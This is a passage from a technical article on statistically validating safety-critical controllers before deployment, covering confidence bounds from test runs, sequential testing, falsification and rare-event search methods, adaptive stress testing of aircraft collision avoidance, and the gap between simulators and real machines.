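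β = Σ (i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

With a single adjustable number, here the bound on the stopping distance, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N.

In a typical set of 299 runs, the candidate's longest stop is about 1.08 m. The theorem supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of stops are no longer than that. The measured distance also shows how small the margin is, since the worst run came within 2 cm of the limit, and a count of failures would miss this.

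Mandrioli and Maggio (2020), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, applied the one-number version to software that changes its own behaviour. Their first system, the Tele-Assistance Service, monitors chronically ill patients and can change a drug dose or send an ambulance. Each of its services has several providers, any of which may fail, and an adaptation layer shifts requests towards the providers that have been working. In each simulated test, Mandrioli and Maggio randomised the number and mix of requests and the providers' availability and reliability, then measured the average number of attempts per request.

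After test 117, the worst average so far was 1.85 attempts. It rose to 2.081 at test 226 and stayed there through the last test, number 500. This supported the claim, with 99.996% confidence, that the average stays at or below 2.081 in 98% of cases. Stopping at 250 tests would have given the same worst case but reduced the confidence to 99.36%. Keeping the original confidence would have meant lowering the claim to 96.03% of cases. The new worst case at test 226 did not refute a bound based on the earlier tests, because such a bound allows a small fraction of worse results.

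Their second system, a video encoder, has to keep each frame small without losing too much of the picture. They ran four adaptation strategies on the same 160 sports videos from YouTube. One strategy, based on model predictive control (which uses a model of the system to optimise the next settings), kept the average excess in frame size below 8,718 bytes on every video, but its worst loss of picture quality was 0.4565 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple learning strategy did reasonably well on both measures, with worst cases of 35,191 bytes and 0.1777. Mandrioli and Maggio attach 99.2% confidence to bounds that hold in 97% of cases, because (1 − 0.03)^160 ≈ 0.008.

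That confidence is correct for each bound separately. The claim that a new video will respect both bounds at once involves two adjustable numbers, so the general formula gives a confidence of about 95%. The paper also lists ε = 0.01 with β = 0.04 as a possible reading of the 160 tests, but ε = 0.01 gives β = 0.99^160, or about 0.20, and β = 0.04 corresponds to ε = 0.02.

Mandrioli and Maggio prefer the scenario theorem to ordinary Monte Carlo averaging partly because averaging offers no general rule for how many tests are enough. That objection applies to averages of quantities with unknown variance, but not to pass-or-fail results, because the Clopper-Pearson interval is valid for any number of runs. In a safety test, the theorem is useful mainly because it gives a bound in metres or bytes without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

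### What the confidence refers to

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. A gate that requires 299 clean runs will accept at most about one in twenty of the candidates that fail at least 1% of the time. The probability that an accepted candidate is safe is a different figure, because it also depends on the share of candidates that are faulty. Suppose that every candidate either never fails or fails in 1% of runs. If one candidate in ten is faulty, about 0.5% of those accepted are faulty. If nine in ten are faulty, the same gate accepts a group in which 31% are faulty.

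Bayesian methods do give a probability for the candidate itself, but they need a prior, which describes what the assessor believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand clean hours, the chance of another thousand is therefore only 50%.

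Each of these bounds applies only to the distribution of scenarios that produced the runs. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety target for robots and vehicles as E_P(s)[f(s)] < θ, where s is a scenario, f(s) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and θ is the acceptable failure rate. The failure rate is averaged over P(s), the distribution of scenarios, so it depends on that distribution.

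The bound applies to other conditions only under a further assumption. If no combination of delay and friction is more than twice as frequent in the warehouse as in the simulation, the real failure probability is at most twice the simulated one. But if 1% of real stops happen on floors that the simulator never generates, and the rest follow the simulated distribution, the best guarantee is a failure probability of at most 0.99ε + 0.01, and more runs reduce only ε.

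In an extended version of their paper, Mandrioli and Maggio (2021) advise engineers to randomise every input that affects performance and is unknown during development, and to hold constant any input that will be constant in deployment. Randomising too much makes the bound needlessly pessimistic. If engineers hold constant an input that later varies, the result does not apply to deployment.

### Running both controllers on the same draws

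A gate for a controller change has to compare the candidate with the current controller. The comparison is most informative when both run on the same random draws, with the same floor, delay and sensor noise. Each draw then has one of four results: both runs are clean, both fail, only the current controller fails (a repaired failure), or only the candidate fails (a new failure).

In the case of the faster robot, every failure is new. Over 100,000 shared draws, the operator should expect about 23 new failures and no repairs. A change that does some good needs more careful counting. Suppose the operator also tests an update to the robot's obstacle detection in a more detailed simulator, with these results over 10,000 draws:

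| | Updated version clean | Updated version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current version clean | 9,953 | 7 |
| Current version fails | 22 | 18 |

Failures drop by 15, from 40 to 25. To judge whether luck explains the drop, the operator needs only the 29 draws on which one version fails and the other doesn't. If the two were equally prone to failure, each of these draws would be like a coin toss, and the update would be the one that fails in 7 or fewer of them only 0.4% of the time. Separate draws for each version would have given weaker evidence, because chance differences between the two sets of conditions would have raised the standard error of the difference from 5.4 failures to about 8.1.

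The update still fails in seven situations that the current version handles. The Clopper-Pearson interval for such new failures is 2.8 to 14.4 per 10,000 stops. The update would pass a gate based on total failures but not one that allows no new failures. The choice of gate depends on how much harm the failures would cause. Fixing three failures that would have dented a shelf does not make up for a new one that injures a person. The operator can also apply the zero-failure bound to new failures alone. In that case, 2,995 shared draws without a new failure show that the rate of new failures is below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

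Pairing the runs requires care with random numbers. If both versions draw from a single stream, they face different conditions from the moment one of them takes an extra sensor reading. Using separate streams for friction, noise and faults, and tying noise values to simulated time, keeps the comparison fair. Mandrioli and Maggio's encoder test was paired, since all four strategies processed the same videos, but they report averages and worst cases for each strategy, not the videos on which one strategy failed and another did not.

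### Stopping early and adding runs

When the sample size is fixed, engineers are tempted to extend a test after a failure. Suppose a gate requires 2,995 clean runs and one run fails. An engineer who knows the Clopper-Pearson figures might extend the test to about 4,740 runs and accept the candidate if no further run fails. Either test alone would wrongly accept a candidate with a failure probability of 0.1% about 5% of the time. Using both gives that candidate a second chance to pass, which raises the rate to about 7.6%. Allowing another extension after a second failure would raise it to about 9%. Stopping at the first failure and rejecting the candidate can never cause a false acceptance.

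A sequential test fixes its stopping rules in advance and controls the error across all its possible stopping points. The classic example, Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far. Suppose the operator considers 1 in 10,000 acceptable and 1 in 1,000 unacceptable, and tolerates about a 5% risk of rejecting a controller with the first rate and about the same risk of accepting one with the second. Each clean run moves the score 0.0009 towards acceptance, each failure moves it ln 10 ≈ 2.3 towards rejection, and the test ends when the score reaches 2.94 in either direction. With no failures, the gate accepts after about 3,270 runs. One failure postpones acceptance by about 2,560 runs, and a second failure within the first 1,840 runs means rejection. The faster robot's true rate lies between the two chosen rates, so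 this test could end in acceptance or rejection.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for comparing a new robot policy with an old one. It is designed for trials on physical robots, where an evaluator can often run only 10 to 60 per policy. After each pair of trials, the evaluator uses STEP and each policy's number of successes to conclude that the new policy is better, conclude that it is not, or continue the trials. STEP spreads a fixed total risk of wrongly accepting the new policy over all the points at which the trials could stop. If the evidence is still weak when the maximum number of trials is reached, the comparison ends without a decision. In simulations and trials on real robots, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods.

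STEP pairs trials by their order and does not assume that both policies faced the same conditions, so it cannot separate new failures from repaired ones. It also requires conditions to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the sequential approach to graded outcomes, which would let an operator use the margin of each stop as well as whether it succeeded.

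### How far the old controller's record carries over

The current controller may have run for years without an accident, and its owner will want to count that record as evidence for the replacement's safety. Some regulation already relies on this kind of reasoning. In the United States, a new medical device can qualify for simplified approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires that changes leave the system at least as safe as before.

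In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examine how much an assessor can conclude from the claim that a new system is no worse than the old one. They represent belief in that claim as a probability c. Among all priors consistent with c and with what the assessor knows about the old system, they choose the one that gives the highest expected failure probability for the new system.

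Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any test of the new system, its expected failure probability could be as high as 11%, because nothing limits how bad it is if either belief is wrong. Clean tests bring this worst-case figure down to 0.5% after 10 tests and to about 0.1% after 1,000. Further clean tests don't lower it, because the assessor's beliefs allow both systems to have a failure rate right at the limit of 1 in 1,000.

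An assessor can get below this floor with more detailed knowledge of the old system, such as good reasons to think it may have no faults. In one calculation, Littlewood and colleagues combine a 50% probability that the old system is faultless with c = 90% and 10,000 clean tests, and find a worst-case expectation of about 3 in 100,000. They chose all these inputs to illustrate the method and know of no case where anyone has put a number on c.

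They also show that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one cannot safely use the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one, even though this seems cautious. Clean tests would quickly lower the probability of the very high failure rates in that prior, since a system with such a rate would probably have failed. But the new system might have a moderate failure rate in the cases where the old one had a high rate. It would still be no worse than the old one, but it would be more likely than one with a high rate to pass the tests and then fail in service. Using the old distribution leaves out this possibility and gives too favourable a result.

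For the faster robot, c is close to zero. The candidate needs more distance to stop than the current controller under every combination of delay and friction, so the current controller's years of clean stops at 1.5 m/s are no evidence that the candidate will stop in time. The case for carrying the record over is stronger after a small repair, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault and reduce reliability by any amount. They think an assessor can gain confidence in the fix only by running the repaired software for a long time without it causing a failure.

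The environment has to stay the same as well. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which engineers reused on Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

### Failure rates too low to sample

Critical systems on airliners have to be far more reliable than a warehouse robot. A common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

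In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argue that testing cannot establish such rates. If the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one system would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They also consider models that extrapolate from the improvement seen as programmers remove bugs. With data from six programs, they estimate that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

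Fast simulation weakens the argument that enough testing would take too long. If 10,000 processors each simulate flight at 100 times real speed, they cover 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. The 3 × 10¹⁰ clean hours needed for 95% confidence would take about three and a half years. Butler and Finelli concede a related exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time to the first failure falls to 16 days. A robot's stop is a similar case if nothing carries over from one stop to the next. Three billion runs at a tenth of a second each would take 10,000 processors about eight hours. But controllers carry internal state from one input to the next, so a fault may appear only after a longer sequence of inputs than a short run contains.

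Even with larger computers, the result still depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator misses a failure in even one flight in a million, the failure rate in service could be a thousand times the rate of 10⁻⁹ that the runs appear to establish. Methods that direct the runs towards failures can reduce the number needed, but their results depend on the simulator in the same way.

Another reply relies on redundancy. If two controllers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, they fail together only about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify the independence. Joint failures might occur once in 10⁷ hours, and a century of testing would still probably show none. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. The same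 doubt applies to an old controller that serves as a backup for its replacement, because the two may share sensors, code and design assumptions.

Prior knowledge, such as evidence from a simple design or a well-understood development process, can also fill part of the gap. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but find that nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior. To conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an assessor essentially has to believe it before the test.

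According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. These positions are compatible because a single failure in a few thousand representative runs is enough to discredit a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹, even though a few thousand clean runs provide almost no support for it.

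## Searching for failures that random runs miss

Random draws take about 4,300 runs on average to produce the candidate's first overrun. A program that uses each result to choose the next delay and friction can find one in fewer than ten runs. This directed search for a run that violates the safety property is called falsification. Falsification doesn't measure how common failures are.

### Three different tasks

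*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes falsification from two related tasks. Here x is everything the simulator varies in a run, p(x) is its probability density, and f(x) is the resulting behaviour. The table gives the answers for the faster robot when delays are uniform, as before, and friction follows the bell curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

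| Task | What it looks for | Answer for the faster robot |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x for which f(x) violates the property | For example, τ = 0.3 s and μ = 0.4 |
| Most likely failure | The violating x with the highest p(x) | τ = 0.3 s and μ just below 0.408 |
| Failure probability | The chance that a random x violates the property | About 2 in 1,000,000 |

A programmer who wants to reproduce a fault needs only one failing run. Likelihood matters because some failures are always possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, so finding it reveals little about the controller under test. A gate that enforces a maximum failure rate needs the failure probability, which neither kind of search provides.

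### A signed margin for every run

To improve on random draws, a search needs a measure of how close each passing run came to failing. A robustness score measures this as a signed margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if the run violates it. Engineers usually write the property in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and compute the score by applying a rule for each part of the formula. For the condition "distance to the obstacle is above zero", the score is the distance itself. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over the whole run, and "eventually" takes the largest.

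The warehouse robot must always keep some distance from the obstacle, so its score is the smallest distance during the run, or 1.1 m minus the stopping distance. An optimiser then treats the score as a quantity to minimise:

| Run | Delay τ | Friction μ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 s | 0.60 | 0.36 m |
| 2 | 0.25 s | 0.50 | 0.19 m |
| 3 | 0.30 s | 0.45 | 0.05 m |
| 4 | 0.30 s | 0.40 | −0.01 m |

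The search ends at the worst corner with an overrun of about 1 cm. A real search would also try some steps in the wrong direction, but in this example every step towards more delay or less friction lowers the score. In a harder problem, an optimiser can get stuck at a point where every small change raises the score, even though a failure exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a step that raises the score. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far and picks the next run where the predicted score is low or still very uncertain.

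A score that combines quantities in different units can make a large violation look small to an optimiser. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses the rule that a drone must stay below 3 m when its battery is under 30%. With battery level b and height h, the score is max(b − 0.3, 3 − h). A drone at 4 m with a 20% battery scores max(−0.1, −1) = −0.1, so the violation looks small even though the drone is a metre too high.

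The maximum also puts a kink in the score, which a model of smooth functions fits badly. Ghosh and colleagues therefore model each condition separately and combine the predictions. This method found far more failures than random testing on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, with 200 runs per test. For one of the two controllers they trained, Bayesian optimisation with a single model of the whole score did worse than random testing.

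### Estimating a probability from biased runs

Once a search has located the dangerous corner, the operator can concentrate runs there and correct for the bias. This is importance sampling. The simulator draws each run from a proposal distribution q(x) instead of p(x), and each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability after N runs is

P̂ = (1/N) Σ (i = 1 to N) [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1{run i fails},

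where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the operator returns to the original uniform ranges but draws μ only from 0.40 to 0.41 and τ only from 0.295 to 0.30 s. This box covers 1/40 of the friction range and 1/40 of the delay range, so each run has a weight of 1/1,600, or 0.000625. About 372 of 1,000 runs in the box fail, so the estimated failure probability is 0.372 × 0.000625 ≈ 0.00023, with a standard error of about 4% of its value. Plain sampling would need about 2.6 million runs for the same precision.

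The method works here because the box contains every failure. If the operator shrinks the box to friction from 0.400 to 0.403 and delay from 0.298 to 0.300 s, all 1,000 runs fail and the estimate is 0.000075. The result looks precise because the runs show no scatter, but it is a third of the true value. In general, q(x) must be above zero wherever a failure can occur under p(x).

Occasionally drawing from elsewhere satisfies that condition but doesn't solve the problem. If one run in ten comes from the full ranges, the estimate is correct on average. But in 1,000 runs there is only about a 1.6% chance of finding a failure outside the small box. Such a failure has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 0.01, more than forty times the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.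 Corso and colleagues recommend watching for large weights, but an operator who has never drawn from the missing region won't see any.

The best proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to p(x). Nobody can construct it in advance, because that requires the probability the test is meant to estimate. The cross-entropy method approximates it by running a batch, fitting a new proposal to the lowest-scoring runs (often the worst 1% to 20%), and repeating until failures are common.

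Recent work tries to make such adaptive proposals more reliable. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines several proposals to cover separate failure regions, and reports accurate estimates on numerical examples with failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds error bounds that hold for a finite number of runs. All these methods need a trustworthy p(x) to compute the weights, and *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that one is rarely available when testing autonomous systems.

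### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting estimates the same probability without a hand-designed proposal distribution. It breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. For the robot, these events are stopping distances over 0.95, 1.05, 1.08 and 1.10 m.

1. The simulator runs 1,000 random stops, of which about 80 exceed 0.95 m.
2. The software discards the rest and copies those 80 until it has 1,000 again. It then makes small random changes to each copy's delay and friction, and undoes any change that shortens the stop to 0.95 m or less or leaves the permitted ranges.
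3. About 12% of the new set exceed 1.05 m. The software copies and varies these in the same way.
4. About 24% of the next set exceed 1.08 m, and about 10% of the set after that exceed 1.10 m.

The failure probability is the product of the four fractions, 0.080 × 0.119 × 0.237 × 0.103 ≈ 0.00023. If the runs within each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 18%. An ordinary test with 4,000 runs, the same number as in the four sets combined, would have a 76% chance of showing at most one failure. Splitting loses part of this advantage because the random changes require extra runs and because copies of the same stop remain similar for a while.

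When a run unfolds over time, the software can save the simulator's state as the run crosses a level and restart several copies from there, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) does. The choice of levels strongly affects how much computation is needed, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026). If the next level is too far away, no run reaches it and there is nothing to copy. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for automated driving, reports that practitioners already use subset simulation, a form of splitting, but see scenarios in which many quantities vary as a key limitation.

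### Choosing disturbances step by step

A robot's stop depends on two numbers fixed at the start. In an encounter between two aircraft, the pilots may manoeuvre differently every second, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with time. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches these sequences with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards which choices work. At each time step the algorithm chooses a disturbance x_t in the simulator's current state s_t, and receives

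- log p(x_t | s_t) while the run continues, so that unlikely disturbances cost more;
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure;
- −m if it ends without one, where m is the miss distance, such as the closest approach of two aircraft.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the whole sequence's likelihood, so with a large enough bonus, the most likely failure has the highest total reward. Lee and colleagues could not see or set the internal state of the software they tested, so their algorithm chose random seeds instead of disturbances and returned to an earlier state by replaying the seeds that had led to it.

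Researchers applied adaptive stress testing (AST) to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. AST found failures in 18 of 100 starting situations, while plain random sampling found none with the same computing time. In a separate test with three aircraft, AST found failures in 25 of 100 situations. Some came from a flaw the developers already knew about, in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages about which should climb and which should descend.

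In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a commercial autonomous truck. They tested the truck's planner as another vehicle cut in front of it, and in each run they added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared AST with a diffusion model, a neural network that in this case learned to generate error sequences that lead to collisions. Both methods had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation.

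| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

Both search methods steer towards collisions, so their percentages are not failure probabilities. By the zero-failure bound, the 2,000 runs without a failure put the failure probability below about 0.15% at 95% confidence. A search can still crash the truck almost every time when the failure probability is that low. AST's higher hit rate does not make it the better method, because it tended to repeat one pattern of failure and its error sequences were on average far less likely under the assumed error distribution than those from the diffusion model.

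Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck could not brake hard enough. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They assumed position errors as large as a sensor specification would allow rather than measuring a real sensor's errors, so the collisions may be rarer on the road than in their model.

Generative models can also miss failures. In one traffic scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a diffusion model covered 80% of the failures known from random sampling and missed some with unusual sideways movement. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a single model for four intersection scenarios missed collisions with cars from some directions, so the developers trained a separate model for each scenario.

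### Failures that only the new version has

A controller change calls for a search aimed only at new failures, which Lee and colleagues call differential adaptive stress testing. Two copies of the simulator, one with the old system and one with the new, run in parallel and receive the same seeds. The reward increases when the new system fails and decreases when the old one does. Miss distances also guide the search towards a close approach with the new system and a wide one with the old.

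They compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, which was then in service. They kept the ten best-scoring sequences from each of 2,700 starting situations, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these sequences, which came from 10 starting situations, ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not. When they swapped the roles, they found 39 sequences, from 22 starting situations, in which TCAS had a near collision and ACAS X did not.

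One of the new failures began with two aircraft closing vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. ACAS X then strengthened its instructions in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS, neither aircraft received an instruction and they passed safely. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but can leave pilots too little time to respond when vertical speeds are high.

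Despite these failures, ACAS X was safer overall than TCAS in a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters. The probability of a near collision was about 0.00017 with ACAS X and 0.00022 with TCAS. These random runs supported replacing TCAS, while the search gave the developers specific encounters to examine. Lee and colleagues judged all the new failures they found to be rare in operation. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

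The simulator assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed, after five seconds for the first instruction and three for later ones. Pairing runs by seed was also imperfect, because the same seed could produce different manoeuvres once the two systems had given different instructions. Flight tests can't easily settle such cases because, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), scripted test flights cover only a few encounters, in which the aircraft can stay safely apart throughout.

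### The smallest change that breaks a controller

Another approach is to search for the smallest deviation from the plant's nominal conditions under which the controller can fail. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) call this tolerance falsification in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*. They look for the parameters δ that minimise the distance ‖δ − δ₀‖ from the nominal parameters δ₀, subject to at least one run having a negative robustness score.

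One search method has two layers. The outer layer proposes a deviation, such as a car that responds too strongly to steering commands, and the inner layer searches for the worst run under that deviation. With 100 deviations and 100 runs for each, one search uses 10,000 simulations. The baseline for comparison was a conventional search that adds distance and robustness into one score. A third version also considered how much the worst run under a deviation resembled the worst nominal run, on the idea that a learned controller is most reliable in situations like those it trained on.

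The table lists the smallest breaking deviation in three searches per method, on a normalised scale.

| Simulated system | Single score | Two layers | Two layers with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circular course | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between two boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
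| Adaptive cruise control | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search found smaller deviations than the single score wherever both produced a result, though the difference for the water tank was tiny. The similarity measure helped in four systems and hurt in two. Each figure is an upper bound on the controller's tolerance, because a better search may find a smaller deviation. For the car on the circular course, the same controller's apparent tolerance fell by more than half from the first method to the third. A gate that compares two controllers by this measure should therefore use the same search method and budget for both.

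For the warehouse robot, the stopping formula gives the exact distance from nominal conditions to each controller's closest failure. With nominal values of τ = 0.2 s and μ = 0.6, and deviations measured in units of 0.1 s for delay and 0.2 for friction, the closest failure is 1.37 units away for the candidate and 2.26 for the current controller. The candidate's closest failure, near τ = 0.277 s and μ = 0.374, lies outside the original friction range, so a search confined to that range would have missed it. These distances depend on the chosen units. If friction varies more in practice than delay does, it should have a larger unit.

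### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds no violation in 10,000 runs, the operator cannot apply the zero-failure bound, because the optimiser selected the runs rather than drawing them independently from the perturbation distribution. In the 82 ACAS X situations where AST found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was reachable or the algorithm had missed one.

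A directed search can miss a failure when nearby runs show no sign of it. For example, suppose the candidate's software also has a fault that skips braking whenever the delay is between 0.1500 and 0.1501 s. This would happen in one random run in 2,000, about twice as often as the failures in the corner. But the stopping distance looks normal on either side of this band, so an optimiser would move toward the corner and probably never try a delay inside the band. Ten thousand random runs would hit it about five times. A directed search should therefore supplement random runs, not replace them.

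An unsuccessful search can rule out more failures if the score is known to change gradually. With the stopping formula, the distance changes by at most 2 m per second of delay and by less than 1.28 m per unit of friction. The first run, in the middle of the ranges, had a margin of 0.36 m, so it alone rules out failures for every delay in the range and any friction from 0.48 to 0.72. Ghosh and colleagues prove a statistical version of this argument. If the conditions in the property are smooth to a known degree and the model's lower confidence limit for the score is above zero everywhere, no failure exists in the tested ranges, with a chosen probability such as 95%. The fault in the narrow delay band would violate the smoothness assumption, and an operator who treats the software as a black box cannot rule out such a fault.

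Without a smoothness assumption, engineers can still measure how thoroughly the runs fill the space. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, the radius of the largest ball that contains no run. But filling the space becomes impractical as the number of quantities grows. A grid with ten values per quantity needs 100 runs for delay and friction, but 10¹⁰⁰ for a sequence of 100 sensor errors.

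It also helps to check that the search can find a known kind of failure. Suppose the operator lowers the candidate's speed from 2.0 m/s to 1.98 m/s and repeats the search that found the 1 cm overrun. The search now ends at the same corner with 6 mm to spare. This is good evidence that the change removed that failure in the simulator, but the 6 mm margin is useful only if the simulator predicts real stopping distances at least that accurately.

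## How the simulator differs from the plant, and how real trials bound the difference

The 6 mm margin at 1.98 m/s is a simulated result. Whether the real robot would also stop in time depends on the third of the six premises, that the simulator responds as the plant does. More simulated runs can't test this premise because they all share the simulator's errors. Testing it requires trials on the real machine or its parts, which take time and may cause damage.

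### Where the reality gap comes from

Contact between surfaces is hard to simulate because it depends on small details. The stopping formula reduces it to one number, μ, but a real tyre's grip changes with load, dust and temperature, and usually drops once the tyre starts to slide. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists contact physics and friction among the main sources of error for robot arms, along with lighting and surface texture, which matter when a controller works from camera images.

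Real motors and brakes also differ from their models. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) lists actuator torque, sensor noise and latency, and reflections in rendered images as hard to model accurately. Real sensor errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, whereas the simplest simulated noise is drawn independently at every step. A controller that averages ten readings removes much of the simulated noise but little of a persistent error.

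Timing differs because a simulator can pause the simulated world while the controller computes. On the warehouse floor, a calculation that takes 20 ms longer than expected adds 4 cm to the distance travelled before the candidate controller responds.

People are also hard to simulate because they adapt to the controller. The simulated pilots in the ACAS X tests always obeyed after a fixed time, but real pilots may hesitate or disagree with an instruction. The warehouse staff are used to a robot that approaches at 1.5 m/s, so recordings of how they step aside don't show what they will do when it approaches at 2.0 m/s.

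Field data can reduce the gap between simulator and plant for particular situations. MazraehKhatiri's tool Surrealist takes the log of a real drone flight and adjusts the simulated obstacles until the simulated drone flies a similar path. It then alters the scene to look for failures in similar scenes. ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots, evaluated an adapted version for six months and adopted it as a gate before each software release. According to MazraehKhatiri, it found weaknesses in the robot's navigation that manual tests had missed. This is good evidence that the simulator can expose real faults, but weaker evidence that its clean results can be trusted, because engineers can try to reproduce a simulated failure on the robot, while a clean run gives them nothing specific to check.

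### How much accuracy a claim needs

Suppose the warehouse robot's brake force rises steadily to its full value over 0.05 s, but the simulator applies full force at once. The real robot then travels about v × 0.05/2 further than the simulator predicts, as if the delay were 0.025 s longer. The table shows how this omission alone affects each controller over the original ranges of delay and friction.

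| | Current controller, 1.5 m/s | Candidate, 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Extra distance | 3.7 cm | 5.0 cm |
| Longest stop, simulated | 0.74 m | 1.11 m |
| Longest stop, real | 0.77 m | 1.16 m |
| Failure probability, simulated | 0 | 0.023% |
| Failure probability, real | 0 | 0.93% |

The simulator is accurate enough to show that the current controller always stops in time, because that controller has 36 cm to spare. It also correctly ranks the candidate as more dangerous, but it understates the candidate's failure probability by a factor of forty. Whether a simulator is accurate enough therefore depends on the claim it is used to support.

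Failure rates are much more sensitive to such errors than average stopping distances are. The brake delay missing from the simulator lengthens the candidate's average stop by only 7%, from 0.75 to 0.80 m. But few simulated stops come near the 1.1 m limit, so this small shift pushes many times more of them over it.

### Recent measurements of agreement

Robotics researchers usually measure how well a simulator agrees with the real robot by running several control policies on both. Most recent studies concern arms that handle objects. Some simulate the arm with a physics engine, and others with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions.

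*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for a surgical robot, defines three measures of agreement. Pearson's correlation coefficient r is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0 if the simulator never puts two policies in the wrong order, and otherwise grows with the real difference between them. The mean bias error is

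MBE = (1/N) Σ (i = 1 to N) (Sᵢ − Rᵢ),

where Sᵢ and Rᵢ are the simulated and real success rates of policy i.

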